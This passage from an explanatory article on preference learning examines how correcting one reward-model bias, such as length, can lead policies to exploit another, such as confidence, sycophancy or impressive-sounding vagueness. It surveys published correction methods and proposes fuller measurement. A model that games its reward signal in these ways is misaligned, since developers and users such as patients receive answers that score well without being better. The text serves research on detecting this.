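A developer can measure the quantities in the table of outcomes directly by training a policy on each version of the score, or at least running best-of-N with each. The paper proves that these measurements are sufficient to identify the outcome, though the proof is short because those quantities define the outcomes. The practical advice is to use at least two starting policies from different model families, and to report length, confidence and sycophancy every time along with answer accuracy.

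Few published studies come close to showing that a bias can be removed without another taking its place. The researchers surveyed 30 papers on correcting biases in preference learning. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, including two whose methods failed only in the researchers' own re-tests. Another 12 showed that the trained or selected answers had improved, but did not report enough about other features to rule out a new bias. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of a policy's answers. None of the 30 measured how confident the policy had become, although a length penalty is likely to affect confidence.

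The published results for the 30 methods can't show whether the methods removed a bias or replaced it with another. Some may still work well, including the one by Fein and colleagues, which improved the results for most of the reward models in the re-test.

Even a full test covers only the features the developer listed. If the policy starts using vague but impressive terms and nobody counts them, the correction will seem to have introduced no new bias.

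### Correcting several biases at once

In the example above, correcting for confidence as well as length prevents the substitution by bringing average confidence back to zero. But accuracy stays at 1.0, below the 1.3 that the original score produced, because the reward for length had also raised accuracy. Correcting more features also increases the chance of removing one that partly reflects quality. Averaging the scores of several judges would not replace these corrections if they all give confident answers higher scores.

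Rubrics with explicit weights are another possible solution, because the developer can change one weight and leave the rest alone. Gaebler and colleagues found that changing a weight shifted the targeted behaviours largely independently, but their models learned from a judge's choices among prepared answers and did not optimise answers of their own. This difference matters because in the length example the developer also changed only one term, and confidence rose only when the policy was free to search for the best score. A fair test would repeat the rubric experiment with GRPO and count the behaviours that changed without the developer intending it.

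A developer may also accept a correction that replaces one bias with another. If it makes a research assistant's proposals much better but slightly more formulaic, it is probably worthwhile. A correction that shortens a medical model's advice but removes some warranted doubts is harder to accept, because a patient can't easily tell that the doubts are missing.

In expert fields, the hardest part is measuring true quality. The length-penalty experiment could use factual questions with known answers, but research proposals and legal opinions have no answer key. A developer who corrected a citation-trained judge's preference for fashionable methods could count how often the policy now used other signs of popularity, such as well-known datasets, but would still need a blind comparison by specialists to find out whether the proposals had improved.
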